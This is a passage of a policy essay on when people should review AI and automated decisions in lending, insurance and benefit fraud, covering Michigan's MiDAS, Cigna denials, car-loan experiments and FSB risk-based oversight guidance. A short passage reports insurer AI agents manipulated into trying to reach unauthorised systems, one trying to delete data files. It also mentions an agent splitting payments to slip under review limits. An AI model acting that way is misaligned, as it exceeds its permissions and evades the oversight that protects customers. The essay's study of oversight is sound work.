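| May 2017, interim | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
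| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |

The correct figures are therefore 85% and 44%, and both cover only people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. Overall, the state reversed about 70% of the 62,784 cases, and WKAR (2017) reports that the state was refunding $20.8 million.

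Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. "Wrong" here means that the finding of fraud could not stand, which is a serious error because such a finding multiplies the debt by five.

#### Why the comparison is not an experiment

In Michigan, the characteristics of a case affected whether it went to the computer or to an investigator, whereas an experiment would have assigned similar cases at random. Most of the automatic findings of intent that federal monitors examined followed an unreturned questionnaire, and claimants who did respond probably had more contact with staff. The district court notes that later reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond. That policy would have raised the reversal rate for automated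 cases regardless of what an investigator would have decided.

The line between cases the computer decided alone and cases with staff involvement is also uncertain. In the final review, the computer alone had resolved 64% of the cases, but in the litigation the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings had potentially come from automatic adjudication. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes staff involvement as including contact with the claimant, but the court record shows that an employee could also just click to confirm that no reply had arrived, or apply the same logic trees as the software.

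Michelle Davison's case shows how little the extra people could add. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and never sent it again after she provided the address of a homeless shelter. An examiner swore that he decided her case himself and that his manager approved it. Both accepted a finding of fraud without hearing from Davison, who eventually won a late appeal.

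Many of the findings involving staff were reversed because they had used the same faulty rule as the computer. In the May 2017 batch, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, a method that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A reviewer who checks only that the software followed a bad rule will approve a bad result. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants the agency managed to contact. These cases support the argument about missing facts, but the first employees had missed those facts, which emerged only in the second review.

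The reversal rates also don't show what share of the system's errors the investigators caught, because the reviews covered only people who received penalties. Suppose MiDAS sends investigators 100 cases, 80 of them against people who committed no fraud. The investigators clear 60 of the 80 and penalise everyone else. Half of their 40 penalties are wrong, but they have caught 75% of the system's errors. The real investigators may have done much better than the 44% reversal rate suggests, or they may have cleared hardly anyone.

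The comparison is some evidence for human involvement, since the gap of 41 percentage points is large and contact with claimants would probably help. It is much better evidence against punishing people for fraud without trying to establish their intent. It gives little reason to think that adding an employee to a badly designed process will make it safe. Defenders of human review cannot dismiss the 44% by saying that those employees were not really reviewing, because an agency or insurer that adopts their policy may end up with the same kind of review.

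The Michigan records also weaken the claim that a named person will answer for each decision. MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage of a case. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee swore that she had made the fraud decisions, but the log has "batch" beside the closing of the cases, about four hours after an employee opened them. Two agency supervisors could be identified as in charge, but they later avoided liability when a federal appeals court held, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

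Michigan's legislators nevertheless concluded that a person should decide. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as amended, now forbids fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The amending act, *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), also stopped the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits, so any later improvement in the accuracy of findings may be due as much to that change as to human review.

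### When there are too many cases to read

The most damaging objection to mandatory approval is that review becomes nominal when the caseload is large enough. In 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months through a process that used AI. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and the system let them reject it without opening the patient's file, according to Healio, citing a ProPublica investigation. A Cigna representative responded that the process was not prior authorisation. But at that speed, the decisions took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, and a rule requiring only a doctor's approval would not have changed how they were made.

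Defenders of human review can reply that an insurer should issue no more refusals than its doctors have time to consider, and should hire more doctors if it wants to issue more. The AMA's insistence that a person examine the records lends some support to this view, because opening a file takes longer than 1.2 seconds. At ten minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 cases would have required 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full-time for two months. That would be expensive but not obviously impossible for a company of Cigna's size, and the cost might discourage it from refusing claims on weak grounds.

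Whether a limit on volume protects customers depends on what happens to unreviewed cases. A shortage of doctors costs the insurer money if it must pay any claim it has not reviewed, but harms patients if those claims wait. Fraud checks before payment usually make claims wait, and this happened in Michigan during the pandemic, after the state's human-review law had taken effect. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site of the Mackinac Center, reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022 and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Withholding the money kept it from fraudsters, but also from any honest claimants in the same queue.

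## The case for autonomous operation with people handling exceptions

Supporters of exception-based operation attribute long queues and 1.2-second approvals to firms requiring human review of more decisions than their staff can read. They would let the system decide ordinary cases and have staff spend the time saved on unusual cases and on checking the system. Banks, insurers and consultancies make versions of this argument, and some regulators have accepted part of it.

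Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, that it "is unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person being involved in "all agent actions". Her examples were agents that trade in financial markets and agents that shop and pay for a customer; she did not discuss loans or claims. She also suggested that AI agents may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, so she was not asking for less oversight. Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, took it as a sign that the Bank might want rules specific to AI after years of insisting that existing ones were enough.

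"All agent actions" also includes far more than a person would check when reviewing every decision. In Allianz's Australian food claims, seven agents carry out many steps and an employee approves one payment. It is reasonable to ask her to approve the payment, but not every step. An insurer could therefore agree with everything Breeden said and still have a person decide every claim.

The Bank of England held three roundtables on AI in late 2025, one for UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems. Part of their reasoning was that nobody can fully trace how a complex model gets from inputs to outputs, so a firm has to judge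 it largely by its results. The firms were describing what slows their own use of AI, and the summary does not record how many of them held each view. It also does not record anyone proposing to abolish approval of individual decisions, though moving effort towards outcomes would make abolishing it easier to defend.

A standing group of industry and academic experts run by the Bank and the FCA has reached similar views. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February 2026 members expected the human in the loop to come under increasing strain as firms moved agents from the back office to market-facing work. The Bank's minutes also show that by June members were suggesting wargaming as an alternative where human review is impractical. In a wargame, a firm simulates bad outcomes and feeds the system unfamiliar data to see how it responds.

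### Speed, volume and the price of review

The argument from speed is strongest where a late decision is useless. Banks have long let software block suspicious card payments because the customer is standing at a till, and an employee's decision an hour later would not help. A wrong block is annoying, but the customer can usually confirm the purchase and try again. Few loans or insurance claims are that urgent, so the argument for automating them is mainly that reviewing so many by hand is expensive.

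McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of an agent doing a customer service task in banking to human oversight, and 20 to 25% to tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. These shares exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, gives no sample or method for the figures. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites them to argue that applying human approval too broadly can undermine the efficiency automation is meant to create.

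The McKinsey figure probably describes exception-based operation already. For customer onboarding (opening an account), McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. If the customer service agent has a similar review rate and every review costs the same, checking all of its work would multiply its variable cost by four to eight. The real multiple would be lower, because an ordinary case takes less time to check than one flagged by a trigger.

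The cost of human review also rises faster with volume than the cost of software does. In one McKinsey example, a conversational agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds only about $5,000. The second 2,500 customers cost about $2 each, compared with $4 to $6 each for the first. If an employee had to approve every account, doubling the number of customers would roughly double the hours of review.

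*In-Class Assignment AIF2*, a university exercise by Osterrieder with invented numbers, gives enough information to calculate what each minute of review costs. A bank receives 10,000 customer chats a day. Its employees cost $25 an hour and handle four chats an hour, so without AI the work takes 2,500 hours and costs $62,500 a day. The bank then introduces an agent that processes every chat and passes 20% to employees. The agent reads 120 million tokens a day at $3 per million and writes 32 million at $12 per million, which comes to $744. The 2,000 chats passed to employees cost $12,500, so the daily total is $13,244 and the bank saves 79%.

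Suppose each of the other 8,000 chats ends in a decision, such as a refund, that an employee must approve. Each minute of review per chat would add about $3,333 a day to the cost.

| Review time per chat | Daily cost | Saving compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,244 | 79% |
| 1 minute | $16,577 | 73% |
| 5 minutes | $29,911 | 52% |
| 10 minutes | $46,577 | 25% |
| 14.8 minutes | About $62,500 | None |

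Reviewing every decision is cheap if a minute is enough for each one. If an employee needs ten minutes to open the account, read the earlier messages and form her own view, most of the saving from automation is lost. The firm therefore saves most by cutting the part of the review in which she is most likely to find a mistake. Supporters of exception-based operation conclude that dropping the approval step is more honest than paying for a cursory review.

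The same arithmetic gives the bank an incentive to send too few chats to employees when people handle only exceptions. Cutting the share that reaches an employee from 20% to 10% would save $6,250 a day, more than eight times the bank's entire token bill. McKinsey advises firms to redesign their workflows so that fewer exceptions arise. The bank could do that by collecting better information from customers at the start, or by loosening the threshold for letting the AI act alone. Both changes would look equally good in the accounts until the mistakes caused by the looser threshold were discovered.

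A firm can save a lot of money without removing people from the process. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

### Car loans decided by a machine and by people

Consumer credit is the best place to test the argument because lenders have used exception-based operation for years. Khoei (2025) explains in *When Models Fail* that in American car lending, the credit analyst who receives a referred application does not see all the factors behind the system's recommendation and makes her own assessment. Mortgage lenders use systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans. These systems return either "Accept" or "Caution", and a person must underwrite any loan marked "Caution".

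*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders. The lender introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the machine, so the two groups of applications were alike at the start, unlike the two groups of fraud cases in Michigan. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

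The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative fall of 6.8%. However, they paid interest rates 0.44 points higher, which presumably accounts for some of the extra profit.

This is strong evidence that software can make a lender's routine decisions at least as profitably as its staff. It is weaker evidence for exception-based operation, because the experiment compared staff deciding alone with software deciding alone, with no human review of the software's decisions and no referral of doubtful cases. The experiment also judged decisions by profit, which is the lender's measure of a good decision. Default rates exist only for people who received loans, so the results cannot show how many applicants who would have repaid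 were rejected by the staff or the software.

#### Consistency between customers

The experiment also shows how discretion can lead human underwriters to treat similar customers differently. When a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and charged a higher interest rate. Dealers could take an application to competing lenders, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to offer a risky borrower a low-rate loan just under that limit. The human underwriters' loans clustered there and went to riskier borrowers. Their rates undercut the machine's by about 0.27 percentage points more there than elsewhere. After three years, the machine's loans just under the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

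Some of those borrowers were no doubt glad of the cheap loan, but its price depended on an employee's interest in closing the deal, and another customer with the same finances might have paid more. The machine gained nothing from closing a deal and applied the same criteria on both sides of the line.

A model that applies the same criteria to everyone can still be unfair. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The platform's underwriting model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so men and Black borrowers received relatively favourable prices. Because the model made these errors consistently, they could be measured. Correcting them is harder. The paper shows that including race and gender in the model would do so, but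 lenders leave those characteristics out to comply with fair lending law.

#### Hard cases

Supporters often say that automation frees people for the cases that need them. BCG's *How retail banks can put agentic AI to work*, for example, recommends refocusing human capacity on exceptions, judgment and dealing with customers. But in the car-loan experiment, as reported in the *Management Science* version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, and people did much worse on complex and risky ones. Taken literally, the result suggests giving people the easy applications, even though they offer no advantage over the machine on those.

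There are two reasons not to take it that far. First, Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex when its chance of default was hard to predict from the data, whereas a claims handler's case is often hard because data is missing. For example, the file may not show that a customer missed a deadline because he was in hospital, but a phone call can establish this. Second, the underwriters had a full mix of simple and complex applications to get through, so the experiment could not show whether they would have judged the complex ones better with half as many files, as supporters of exception-based operation promise.

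### When the pandemic changed the borrowers

Khoei finds that automated lending lost its advantage after COVID-19 arrived. She compared new-car loans from 2018 to 2022 at lenders that automate almost every decision with loans at lenders that use both software and people. After the pandemic began, default rates at the highly automated lenders rose relative to the mixed ones, by 1.2 percentage points within a year of the loan and 2.6 points within three years. These are large differences, since only 1.2% of all borrowers in the study defaulted within a year and 4.7% within three.

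She also compared decisions within two mixed lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, where applicants just above certain credit scores were more likely to get an automatic decision than those just below. Automatic and human decisions performed about equally before the pandemic. Afterwards, she estimates, automatically approved loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. That estimate is hard to take at face value, because only 2.7% of the loans in this sample defaulted in that time. It applies to the roughly 8% of borrowers for whom crossing the threshold changed whether the decision was automatic. An estimate that depends on so few people can easily be too large, so the comparison between lenders is a safer guide.

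Khoei's explanation is that stimulus payments and permission to postpone debts had raised credit scores, and the models didn't adjust for this. Human underwriters approved smaller loans over shorter periods, presumably because they knew people were losing their jobs. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

Her findings count against removing people altogether, but less clearly against exception-based operation, because the mixed lenders that did better used a form of it. They also reveal a weakness in how exception-based systems select cases for human review. An applicant whose score has risen for reasons unrelated to his finances looks unusually safe, so nothing triggers a referral.

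The mixed lenders also struggled to return decisions to people, while the fully automated lenders had nobody to return them to. The mixed lenders moved only 2.6% of their lending from automatic to human decisions, which Khoei attributes to underwriters already being busy and recruits needing long training.

### What exception-based operation needs

A firm that lets AI decisions take effect by default needs triggers that pick out the right cases, and enough monitoring to learn when they fail to, which many UK firms lack. It also needs a way to stop the system and a way to handle the work afterwards, because the power to stop the system is worth little if using it would be too disruptive. If the agent in Osterrieder's bank failed, staff with the capacity for 500 hours of chats a day would face 2,500, and four customers in five would have to wait.

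Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. At the February meeting of the Bank's AI consortium, some members worried that a switch meant to shut down a faulty system could block payments across the financial system. Members also observed that agents can act too fast for the usual process of alerting a manager and waiting for an answer. For some high-risk uses, they suggested circuit breakers that a firm defines in advance. Breeden raised the similar idea of controls that could limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse.

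Limits work best when the model cannot override them. In June the consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed software that carries out its actions. An insurer's AI agent might recommend paying $30,000 for spoiled food, but ordinary code would block any payment over $300.

The system's actions should be as reversible as possible. A firm can often arrange this by delaying when a decision takes effect. If it holds an automatic payment overnight or treats a refusal as provisional for a week, a person has time to undo a mistake before it does much harm. The delay gives up some of the speed that justified automation, and it cannot make every decision safe. If a loan is wrongly refused and then approved a week later, the customer may already have lost the house he wanted to buy.

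### When one fault affects thousands of customers

A faulty system can treat every customer wrongly before anyone looks, while a careless claims handler makes mistakes only in her own files. Reviewing each decision slows the system down and gives someone a chance to notice the fault, though it does not necessarily prevent the harm, as the Michigan fraud cases showed.

Supporters reply that a firm can limit the damage without reading every case. It can cap the number or total value of automatic decisions each day. A cap on value limits wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals, which need a separate cap. The firm can also set the system to stop when a measure such as the refusal rate or the average payment leaves its usual range.

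Organisations can also release a new system in stages. Suppose an insurer decides 1,000 claims a day and a new version of its software gets 2% of them wrong in the same way. If employees audit 50 random claims a day, they have a 64% chance of drawing at least one mistake on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third. By then the system has made about 60 wrong decisions. If the insurer first gives the new version only 50 claims a day and audits them all, the chance of finding a mistake is the same, but only about three customers are affected in those three days. The calculation assumes that employees recognise a mistake when they see one. The car lender in Jansen and colleagues' experiment could also compare the system's results with those of people, because it kept sending half of its applications to people.

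These safeguards are good at containing sudden, visible faults, but they can miss others. An automatic stop responds to a change, so it is unlikely to react to a model that has overcharged women since its first day. A staged release cannot reveal how the system will behave in a pandemic that begins two years later. In June, members of the Bank's consortium also described errors that spread gradually through many firms and come to light only when somebody compares the firms. The FCA may provide a partial remedy. Legal 500 reports that it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses.

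An employee who approved each loan would probably not notice a slow fault of this kind either. A woman's interest rate that is half a point too high looks ordinary in her file. The error appears only when someone compares thousands of loans with what the borrowers repaid, and a lender can make that comparison whether or not a person approves each loan.

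## The case for setting the amount of review by risk

A firm can set the amount of human review for each type of decision according to the harm a mistake could do. A bank, for example, can let software change addresses, call in an employee when a refund looks unusual, and have an employee make every decision to refuse a loan. Financial supervisors now favour this middle position, and both sides already accept part of it. The AMA wants a person to examine refusals of care but supports automation that speeds up approvals, and many supporters of exception-based operation want fixed limits on what a system can do alone.

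A firm that sets the amount of review by risk is operating by exception, with the type of decision as a trigger for review. This trigger has one large advantage over a confidence score. If an insurer sends every proposed denial to a claims handler, every wrongful denial reaches her, even if the model is inaccurate or scored the denial as near certain.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

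The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. One practice ties the intensity of human oversight to the materiality and risk of each use of AI, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. Firms should also define the specific conditions under which an agent must ask a person for approval.

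The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a draft in June. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and asks for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for risk classes because a year of handling small refunds well is some reason to trust a clerk with larger ones, but weaker evidence that an agent can handle them.

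The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains how a firm might rate its systems by materiality and risk. Materiality is how important a use is to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet key legal duties, including duties to customers. Risk is the potential to harm the firm or its customers. A system can rate low on materiality and high on risk. For example, an agent with a minor task may have access to a lot of sensitive data, and could do serious damage if it acted outside its limits.

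A firm that averages a system's ratings for complexity, explainability and consequences could badly underestimate the risk. Michigan's MiDAS software would have looked safe on the first two, because it was simple and anyone who read its rules could have explained its results, but it accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A simple system with the power to impose penalties can do as much harm as a complicated one, so a good score for simplicity should not cancel out a bad score for consequences.

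The draft also separates inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains after them. A firm should set the amount of review by inherent risk. An insurer that used residual risk might rate its claim denials as low risk because a handler approves each one, then drop the approvals because of that rating, even though it was correct only while the approvals continued.

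#### Matching the form of oversight to the use

The FSB's draft gives examples of several forms of oversight. It suggests that a human approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. For a chatbot that answers routine enquiries, it suggests that employees step in only where necessary, as when software detects frustration or there are more requests than the system can handle. It also gives the example of letting customers appeal a refused loan if they suspect bias.

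These examples do not show which decisions need human review. In the health insurance example, a person reviews approvals, which the AMA would let insurers automate. The loan example provides a remedy after a refusal but does not require a person to review the refusal first. The draft calls its practices a menu, and two firms could follow it in good faith and reach opposite results for the same decision.

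It is more specific about agents that move money, especially customers' money. Firms can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. They can also keep records of each transaction the agent makes, and can deny it direct access to payment systems so that an employee has to carry out the payment.

Other authorities have taken a similar approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervisory work, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. Its themes include meaningful human oversight, routes for escalating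 cases, and firms that put governance in place only after deployment. The law firm TLT had written in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that it expected the publication to set clearer benchmarks.

Whether human review helps depends on how ambiguous a decision is as well as how risky it is. The AI Decision Matrix, from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, sorts decisions by both. A large life insurance payment on a valid policy is risky but may involve little ambiguity, so a second check of the recipient's bank details is probably more useful than a second opinion on the claim. Whether a late parcel deserves a $15 goodwill payment is ambiguous but carries little risk, so a retailer can let software decide and set it to favor paying. A person's judgment is most valuable when a decision is both risky and ambiguous, for example when an insurer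 disputes that a patient needed an operation.

### Six decisions sorted by risk

The FSB leaves firms to classify their own decisions. The table shows one reasonable way to apply its criteria to six common decisions, before accounting for any binding legal duties.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Address change | Exceptions only | It is usually easy to reverse. A person checks it if a request for a new card or a large payment follows soon afterwards. |
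| Small refund | Exceptions only, with limits per customer and per day | A mistake costs little, and reviewing the refund may cost more than paying it. |
| Large refund | Per-decision review above a set value | The firm may never recover money sent to the wrong person. |
| Loan approval | Exceptions only for ordinary loans; a person decides large or unusual ones | Missed repayments eventually reveal bad approvals, though the borrower suffers in the meantime. |
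| Loan refusal | Per-decision review, unless the applicant fails a fixed condition such as a minimum age | The lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. |
| Claim denial | Per-decision review | The customer may go without treatment or repairs, and the insurer saves money when it is wrong. |

Approvals and refusals differ mainly in who bears the loss from a mistake. A lender that approves a bad loan loses money, so it has a reason to look for the cause. If it refuses a good customer, it loses only profit that never appears in its accounts, while the customer may lose a car or a home. An insurer gains from a wrongful denial unless the customer challenges it. Reviewing refusals therefore directs human attention to the mistakes that the firm has the least incentive to find.

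Setting the amount of review by risk also takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its system proposes to refuse 300. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the applications would take about 167 hours, or 24 employees working seven hours a day. Reviewing only the refusals would take 50 hours, or about seven employees.

The loan refusal row is the most open to dispute, because the car-loan experiment gives little reason to think that a person reading the same data would decide better than the software. A reviewer is more useful if she can question the applicant, for example about a recent fall in income, but that takes longer than ten minutes. A lender with too few staff for that could review only the refusals near the cut-off and approve a random share of the others, small enough that it can afford the losses. The repayments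 on those loans would let it estimate how many good applicants it turns away, although some of the borrowers would be left with debts they could not repay.

Requiring human review only for refusals has side effects. Approved customers get an answer in seconds while refused ones wait in a queue, and a long enough wait amounts to a refusal. The lender can also avoid review by offering a loan at a very high interest rate instead of refusing it, so it should count an offer far worse than the customer asked for as an adverse decision. Wrong approvals also harm borrowers who cannot repay their loans, and these borrowers are unlikely to appeal until they miss a payment.

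### Releasing a system in stages

A risk class indicates how much review a type of decision needs once the firm knows how well the system performs, but a new system has no performance record. According to the FSB's draft, financial firms often start with AI in less critical operations and extend it as they gain confidence. If a supplier will not give enough information about its product, the draft suggests testing it more before launch, limiting its first use to low-risk work, and having people oversee it more closely, at least temporarily.

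An insurer could introduce a claims system in four stages. In the first, the software assesses every claim, but its answers have no effect, and handlers decide the claims without seeing them. The insurer then compares the two sets of answers. A disagreement does not show which answer was wrong, so an experienced handler who sees neither should decide the disputed claims again, along with a sample of those on which the software and the staff agreed. This stage adds no risk for customers, and the insurer learns how often its own staff make mistakes, which gives it a fair standard for the software.

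In the next stage, full review, the software proposes a decision and a handler approves or changes it. Handlers may make few changes because they have stopped really checking the proposals, so a low rate of changes does not show that the系统 is ready for more freedom. The FSB's draft recommends investigating employees who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, and also those who often override them, since frequent overrides may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The insurer should also continue the first stage's blind checks on a random sample of claims.

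At the sampled stage, most claims take effect without review, and handlers check a random sample as well as every claim that meets a trigger. If handlers check 300 random claims and find no mistakes, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the insurer decides 10,000 claims a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a week. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, handlers would need to check about 3,000 random claims and find no mistakes.

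A sample of all claims also contains too few rare, serious decisions to measure their error rate reliably. If 5% of claims end in denial, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 denials. Even if reviewers find no mistakes among those 15, the true error rate for denials could be 18%. Evidence that supports paying claims automatically therefore doesn't justify denying them automatically, and the insurer must sample denials separately before it relaxes their review.

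In the last stage, people review only the exceptions and a small sample of the other decisions. The insurer should keep auditing that sample for as long as the system runs, because otherwise it would have little basis for deciding whether the system should keep operating autonomously.

The insurer also needs rules for returning to fuller review. The FSB's draft includes triggers for changing the form of oversight, based on measures of performance or requests from users. An error rate above a preset limit is one such trigger. A new version of the model should be another, because the old record is for different software. The FSB's final report adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If an insurer gives a claims agent the power to cancel policies,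 it should return the agent to full review for cancellations, even if the model is unchanged.

Outside events can also require a return to full review, as the pandemic did in car lending. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers cannot do this in practice. Reviewers who stay may also have lost the skill through lack of practice, and DIGIT reports that the FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

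### When a low-risk class is wrong

A risk class usually describes the task a firm has given the system, but the harm depends on everything the system can do. DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's report in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A risk class based on the agents' official tasks would have covered neither action. The firm therefore has to rate an agent's access as well as its task, and remove any access the task does not require.

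A large firm can also underestimate harm to its customers. A refused $250 claim is trivial to an insurer, and a rule based on value would put it in the lowest risk class, but it may leave a customer with no savings short of food for a week. The FSB's definition of risk includes harm to customers, but the firm can judge that harm only if it knows something about their circumstances.

#### Small mistakes that add up

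An insurer that underpays 500,000 claims by $4 each keeps $2 million of its customers' money, but rating each claim separately would put all of them in the lowest risk class. The insurer should also rate the whole stream of decisions by asking what would happen if the system made the same mistake in every one. The payment formula may deserve intensive human review even though the individual payments do not, because one employee who examines the formula for a week could prevent more harm than a hundred who approve its results.

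If the system can pay refunds of up to $300 without review, a customer can avoid review of a false $900 claim by splitting it into three claims of $300. An agent trying to close cases quickly might divide a payment in the same way without intending to deceive. A monthly limit on the total paid to each customer catches both, but also sends some honest customers with several claims to an employee.

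#### Minor steps before major decisions

The FSB draft uses document sorting as an example of a narrow administrative task, but a sorting error can lead an insurer to deny necessary care. If software files a surgeon's letter under the wrong patient, the doctor reviewing a proposed denial will find no evidence that the operation was necessary, and she may refuse it even after reading the file carefully. The insurer has a human reviewing the right decision, but the error occurred in an earlier step that nobody reviewed.

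An error in an address is trivial when an agency is mailing a newsletter, but it became serious in Michelle Davison's case because Michigan's process treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt.

One remedy is to give each step the risk class of the most serious decision that depends on it. Applied strictly, this would put nearly everything an insurer does in the highest class, because almost any piece of information can contribute to a denial. Reviewing the links between steps is more practical. The doctor should be able to open the original documents and search for missing ones, and the insurer should ask the patient about a missing document before counting it against him. The FSB's draft also suggests recording an agent's key intermediate steps, which would help an investigator trace a wrong denial to a misfiled letter, but only after somebody has noticed the error.

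### Who chooses the class

Firms have a reason to put decisions in a lower risk class. If the lender with 300 proposed refusals a day moved them from per-decision review to review of exceptions only, it would save up to 50 hours of work a day, or $1,250 at $25 an hour. The manager who proposes the change can point to that saving immediately. The applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses bear most of the harm, and few of them will know that the lender reclassified their decisions.

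A manager with a target for reducing costs can underrate a system's risk without being dishonest, because the rating involves judgment and the manager will tend to find reassuring arguments persuasive. The FSB's voluntary draft guidance does little to correct this, because it leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate. It does recommend monitoring after deployment by staff who had no part in designing the system. A firm could also have such staff set the risk rating and require written evidence each time they lower it.

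Compliance staff may err in the other direction, since they are more likely to be blamed for a scandal than for a slow queue. If they put address changes and small refunds in the highest class, reviewers have less time for denials, so nominal review becomes more likely in the cases where it does the most harm. Random audits within each class can correct both tendencies. If decisions in a low-risk class keep causing serious harm, the firm should move them to a higher class. If reviewers catch the errors the firm plants in a high-risk class but find almost nothing else to correct, the firm has grounds for lowering that class.

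The timing of the rating also affects how honestly the firm rates the risk. Before launch, a high rating delays the system and reduces the planned savings. Once the system is running and the reviewers have moved to other work, the same rating means bringing them back, and whoever proposes it has to argue that the firm has been taking too much risk for months.

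## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Per-decision review depends on people being able to tell when the system is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. By promising that an employee will make the final decision, an agency can adopt an unreliable fraud model that it could not otherwise defend. If the model accuses an innocent person, the agency and the vendor can then blame the employee.

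Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. An insurer has no electorate, but its regulator or board could ask for the same evidence, such as a trial in which claims handlers review files containing known mistakes.

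In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues for making such tests compulsory. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because firms can use it to make a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does.

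The replies to Green mostly accept that oversight often fails, but deny that failure is inevitable. Gaube and colleagues hold that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether she can act on them effectively. They would also divide the work among claims handlers, who check single decisions, developers, who watch for declining performance across many decisions, and compliance officers, who enforce the rules. Defenders of per-decision review can add that public approval of a system doesn't help a customer whose letter it misreads a year later. Green would allow human review where evidence supports it, so much of the disagreement is about what the evidence shows.

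### When people have the final say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as happens when a human reviews every decision.

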